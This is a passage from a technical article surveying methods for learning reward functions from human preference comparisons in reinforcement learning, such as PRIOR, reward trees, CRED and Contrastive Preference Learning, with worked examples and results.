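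A good first policy is not enough for a designer who plans to retrain, because the new agent may use a better algorithm or a larger network, and it will begin with behaviour that the first agent stopped showing long ago. McKinney and colleagues therefore want retraining to be a standard part of evaluation. Retraining takes extra computing time but no new preferences, although in a real task someone still has to judge whether the second agent succeeds.

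A reward function transfers to another environment only if it is correct for states and outcomes that the first environment may never have produced. Training a second agent in the original environment can't test those, so someone who wants to use the reward function in other buildings has to test it there.

Stronger optimisation can expose mistakes in the reward that a weaker agent never finds. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on some reward models worked better than training on the true reward for the first few passes through the data. With enough further training, however, the true reward earned by policies trained on those models levelled off sooner and could start to fall. A reward that is safe for a short training run may therefore be unsafe for a long one, or for a more capable agent that finds the same mistakes sooner.

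Inspection depends most directly on the reward's numerical values. Anyone who took the strange corridor reward literally would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to turn back just before the goal. But inspection can also reveal errors that other tests miss. When Tien and colleagues plotted how the Reacher reward responded to each input, they found the bonus for joint speed that 1,770 test comparisons had not revealed.

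## Which methods recover more of the intended structure?

Comparisons of equally long segments can't determine the overall level of the reward, and a few dozen of them reveal little about how a segment's score divides among its steps. A method that recovers more of the intended reward has to use other information. It can assume something about which steps matter, restrict the form of the reward function, start from a hand-written reward, or use comparisons from other environments.

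### Assumptions about which steps matter

PRIOR, which came closer to the oracle reward than PEBBLE in the eight-by-eight grid, adds two penalties to the usual loss. Verma and Metcalf call them soft constraints because a reward function that violates them gets a higher loss but isn't ruled out.

The first penalty uses a small transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the last state of a segment from the earlier ones. The transformer gives each earlier state an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. Verma and Metcalf assume that states with higher weights should get a larger share of the reward. They convert the learned rewards into shares with softmax, which raises e to the power of each reward and divides each result by their sum. The penalty grows with the difference between these shares and the attention weights.

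On its own, this would raise the reward of an important state even if the state was important because something went wrong there. The second penalty therefore uses a classifier that takes both segments and predicts which one the judge preferred. Its gradients measure how much a small change to each step would change that prediction. PRIOR makes all the gradients in the losing segment negative, then penalises rewards whose shares across the two segments differ from the shares the gradients imply.

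Instead of exact positions, both models take as input eight true-or-false symbols, which record whether the agent is at each of the grid's four edges and in each of its four corners. Verma and Metcalf argue that people think in such terms when they choose between segments. In this grid the symbols are also a strong hint, because the goal is in the bottom-right corner and one symbol is true only there. All eight are false in the 36 cells away from the edges, so the models can't distinguish those cells. A version of PRIOR without symbols still produced a policy that reached the goal, but recovered the reward less well.

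Neither penalty explains why PRIOR's rewards had the right sign. Suppose the learned rewards in a three-step segment are −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. Their softmax shares are 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47. Adding 1 to each reward gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, with the same shares, because the extra factor of e cancels. The constant also cancels in the second penalty and in the preference loss. PRIOR's whole loss is therefore the same for a negative reward and for a copy shifted up to be positive, provided both fit in the network's output range of −1 to 1. The negative sign probably came from the network's starting weights and the course of training, so another run might not reproduce it.

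The penalties can improve how the reward is spread over the steps. Consistent with this, PRIOR's rewards were closer to the oracle's than the other method's were when both methods' rewards had to be negative. This result compares learned and oracle rewards directly, but it comes from a single grid.

Their 2024 method, Hindsight PRIOR, also uses a predictive model but drops the classifier and the symbols. It sums the learned rewards in a segment and divides the total among the steps in proportion to their attention weights, which gives each step a target reward. If the total is 6 and three steps have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their targets are 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The penalty is the average squared difference between the learned rewards and these targets.

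The targets do depend on the level of the reward, but they can be wrong because attention weights are never negative, which gives every target in a segment the same sign as the segment's total reward. If a segment contains one step in lava (−1) and one on food (+1), its total is 0 and so are both targets. The penalty then pulls two correct rewards towards 0, and the judge's answers have to counteract this.

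Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on simulated robots, with an error-free scripted judge and five runs per task:

| Tasks | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld (six robot-arm tasks) | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| DeepMind Control (three locomotion tasks) | 0.59 | 0.48 |

A score of 1 means that the agent's average performance over training matched that of an agent trained on the oracle reward. PEBBLE was ahead on only one of the nine tasks, a four-legged walk, by 0.66 to 0.65. Dividing the total equally among the steps did about as well as PEBBLE, so the attention weights seem to contribute something. But they can't replace the judge's preferences, since the agent learned nothing when Verma and Metcalf made the penalty so strong that it swamped those preferences.

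The scores measure the policy's performance under the oracle reward, and a method that learns faster gets a higher score even if its final policy is no better. Verma and Metcalf describe these gains as better "reward recovery" and note that scripted judges make it possible to compare the learned and target rewards directly, but they report no such comparison. The results are good evidence that dividing the credit this way helps agents learn, but they don't show whether the learned rewards have the right sign or relative sizes.

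### Rewards that people can read

In the FoodLava maze, Bewley and Lecue used a reward tree, which restricts the form of the reward function. The tree sorts each step into a leaf through a series of yes-or-no questions, and all steps in the same leaf earn the same reward.

Their algorithm first uses the comparisons to estimate a score for each whole episode. It then divides that score evenly over the episode's steps and gives each leaf the average for the steps that reach it. Suppose two episodes of 200 steps have scores of 200 and −200, so their steps count as 1 and −1. If the first episode spends 30 steps in a leaf and the second spends 10, the leaf's reward is

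(30 × 1 + 10 × (−1)) / 40 = 0.5

To grow the tree, the algorithm repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the squared error within the leaves. It then removes questions one at a time and keeps the tree that best predicts the judge's answers, with a small penalty for each leaf. Training the whole tree at once by gradient descent would be more direct, but *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this produces questions that mix several features and are much harder to read.

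A readable reward is most clearly useful where learning failed. In the RoboCar task, a car has to drive to a randomly placed goal. Agents trained on a reward learned from people's comparisons sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The first two questions in the reward tree were sensible and rewarded the car for being near the goal. The next questions penalised it for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, rewarded it for facing away from the goal.

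Bewley and Lecue traced the corridor to the recordings. The car always started facing right, and in most successful episodes it drove straight ahead to the goal. The learned reward therefore treated driving straight as success, and a reader could see which question caused the error.

In another task, a spacecraft has to land gently. One tree highly rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. In a second run, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units, and the landings became softer.

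A tree can therefore still put reward in the wrong place, but the mistake is easier to find. Bewley and Lecue compared the tree with the maze's layout, and the learned scores of whole episodes with the true ones. Neither comparison tests whether trees get the zero point right, because the episodes were all the same length.

A reward function can be readable without performing much worse. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found in *Reward Learning with Trees* that a later version of the tree-based method was broadly competitive with neural networks on harder tasks with many inputs.

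### Repairing a reward written by hand

A designer often knows roughly what to reward, but learning a reward from scratch doesn't use that knowledge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead start with a hand-written reward and train a neural network to produce a correction to add to it. In each round, they train an agent on the corrected reward, and a judge compares the agent's episodes with those of a reference policy, such as one that copies a few human demonstrations.

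The loss has three terms. The first is the usual preference loss. The second applies when the hand-written reward already ranks a pair of episodes as the judge does, and it penalises any change to either episode's total reward. The third applies when the hand-written reward ranks the pair wrongly. It penalises changes to the preferred episode's total, which favours correcting the ranking by lowering the other episode's reward. This design assumes that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by rewarding something too much, as with the sprinkler in the tomato grid.

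Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain the strategy with an example like this one, in which an agent picks one of four doors and the reference policy always picks B:

| Door | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The agent starts with door A. The judge prefers B, so the method lowers A's reward below 3. After this single answer, the agent picks D, the best door. With a hundred doors, a learner that compared random pairs would need about 50 answers on average before A came up.

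The repaired reward in this example still has the wrong value for every door, and such errors can matter. Suppose C's true reward were 12. After the first answer, the agent would pick D as before, and the judge would prefer D to B. The hand-written reward also ranks D above B, so the method would change nothing and the agent would never try C.

The penalties also help with the zero point by keeping the reward near the level the designer chose. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, adding a constant to every step of a 100-step episode changes its discounted total by about 63 times that constant, and the second and third terms penalise this change. They don't penalise corrections that cancel out within an episode, so they do less to keep the reward on the right steps.

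Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato grid and on simulations of merging traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. After two rounds, its agents outperformed those of every rival method in three of the four tasks. In the traffic task, they matched agents trained on a reward learned from scratch. The two rounds used 722 scripted answers in the tomato grid and 12,482 in the lockdown task, so the method needs "few preferences" only in a relative sense.

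Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference. In the tomato grid, replacing the hand-written reward with a random neural network stopped the method from finding a near-optimal policy. Most of the useful extra information therefore seems to come from the hand-written reward. That reward need not be very accurate, because the method recovered from one that penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes, although it needed more answers.

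New agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards, a test that many learned rewards fail, also did nearly as well as possible in the traffic, lockdown and insulin tasks, although much longer training eventually made the insulin agents worse. All these results measure true return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not compare the repaired rewards with the oracle's values, apart from describing what went wrong in the tomato grid.

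### Comparisons from more than one environment

Testing in a second environment can rule out reward functions that no policy test in the first could. In the earlier example of the icy step, many pairs of rewards for the two landings average −1 on the original ice, but only a reward of −1 for both landings also averages −1 on the gritted ice.

New environments also help separate concerns that usually go together, such as fuel and time in Roadworld. If one route takes 10 minutes and 1 litre of fuel and another takes 20 minutes and 2 litres, anyone who wants to save both time and fuel picks the first, so the choice doesn't show how much each matters to them. On a map where the 10-minute route uses 3 litres and the 20-minute route uses 1, the choice shows whether they would use two more litres to save ten minutes.

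CRED, the method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), generates maps on which to compare routes. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and maintains a probability distribution over the weights. In each round, it draws several sets of weights from this distribution and trains a policy for each. It then selects the two routes from these policies whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. An outer search varies the map to make this comparison as informative as possible.

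Tung and colleagues tested CRED in a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass, with ten simulated users who had different weights. They learned the weights on one map, apart from the imagined ones, and tested the resulting policies on others:

| How the method chose its comparisons | Return lost | Actions matching the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from random behaviour | 4.4% | 92% |
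| Routes from one policy, based on the average weights | 6.3% | 93% |
| The same, with imagined maps | 4.8% | 92% |
| Routes from several policies, without imagined maps | 4.5% | 92% |
| Full CRED | 0.7% | 98% |

Imagined maps helped much more when the routes came from several policies, because a new map reveals little if the two routes on it don't represent different priorities. On a real street network, adding imagined maps to the single-policy method raised its loss from 0.6 to 3.5 per cent, while full CRED's loss was 0.01 per cent.

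CRED addresses errors in the relative sizes of rewards. Its reward is a weighted sum with no added constant, so there is no separate level to learn. Tung and colleagues measured how certain the weight estimates were and how the resulting policies behaved. They knew each user's true weights but did not report how far the estimates were from them. All the users were simulated, so the study does not show how well people can judge routes through places that don't exist.

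### Inspecting a finished reward

None of these methods guarantees the right reward, so a designer may still want to examine the learned reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) for a gridworld where an agent earns a reward of 1 for covering a goal square. The goal is in the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the reward network takes as input an image from before each move and one from after it.

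Michaud and colleagues first calculated how strongly each pixel affected the predicted reward. The network responded almost entirely to the second image. This was odd because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so detecting success should require the first image too. They guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if none was.

They checked this with handmade images. When they removed the goal, the predicted reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put in two goals and the agent covered one, the prediction was close to 0. With many goals, it was negative.

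Michaud and colleagues trained new agents in a grid with two goals, using a learned reward that was near 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Surprisingly, these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The mistake in the learned reward would matter in a grid with an object that removes all the goals, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object.

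Blurring parts of the screen in the Atari game Seaquest showed that the learned reward depended most consistently on the score display. The network could predict the reward from changes in the digits, without learning anything about the game. In Breakout, where the score display updates one step too late to be useful, the learned reward depended on the position of the ball.

Michaud and colleagues trained these networks on the true reward values, which give a learner much more information than preferences do. A learned reward can therefore depend on the wrong features even when the training data include the exact reward for every example.

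Their tools treat every change in reward as important, including changes that can't affect behaviour. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) therefore search for a simpler version of the reward before plotting it. They allow only potential shaping, and look for the potential that minimises either the average size of the rewards or how much they change from one step to the next. In the earlier example of two rooms, the average size of the reward over the four moves is 5 with shaping and 0.5 without it, so minimising average size would favour the original. In a task that can end, the search must keep the potential of the terminal state at 0, or it could cancel a harmful constant shift and make a faulty reward look correct.

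In a ten-by-ten gridworld, using potential shaping to simplify rewards worked well when Jenner and Gleave had shaped the rewards themselves. A confusing pattern of colours became a single bright goal square. Rewards learned from preferences stayed noisy, although the goal was usually somewhat easier to see. Potential shaping could not remove the noise, so these rewards were not just complicated versions of the correct one. Jenner and Gleave compared the learned and oracle rewards by eye and did not measure the size of the errors.

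### Doing without a reward function

If people judge segments by regret, a learner can train a policy directly, without learning a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Under the best policy, an action's probability grows exponentially with its advantage, so the logarithm of the probability can replace the advantage in the preference formula.

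Suppose the policy steps forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers a single step forward to a single step back is

1 / (1 + e^−(ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)) = 0.9

Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the judge's answers. This is ordinary supervised learning, without a separate stage where an agent explores the environment and collects rewards. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same formula.

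This approach avoids the zero-point problem. In the corridor, an agent went back and forth because its learned advantages were all 1.5 too high. Log-probabilities can't all be too high, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policy also uses them one step at a time instead of collecting them as rewards. The method still depends on the regret model, so it may learn the wrong policy if judges add up rewards instead.

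Learning a policy directly from preferences also leaves the designer without a reward to inspect, compare with the oracle or reuse. Jenner and Gleave call transfer to new conditions a major reason for learning a reward. Suppose someone blocks the passage on the shortest route to the goal. With a reward of −1 per step, a new agent can learn the detour without another answer from the judge. A policy learned directly from preferences would still head for the blocked passage. Its log-probabilities are a poor substitute for a reward because they give a low score to the first step of the detour, which was a mistake only while the passage was open.
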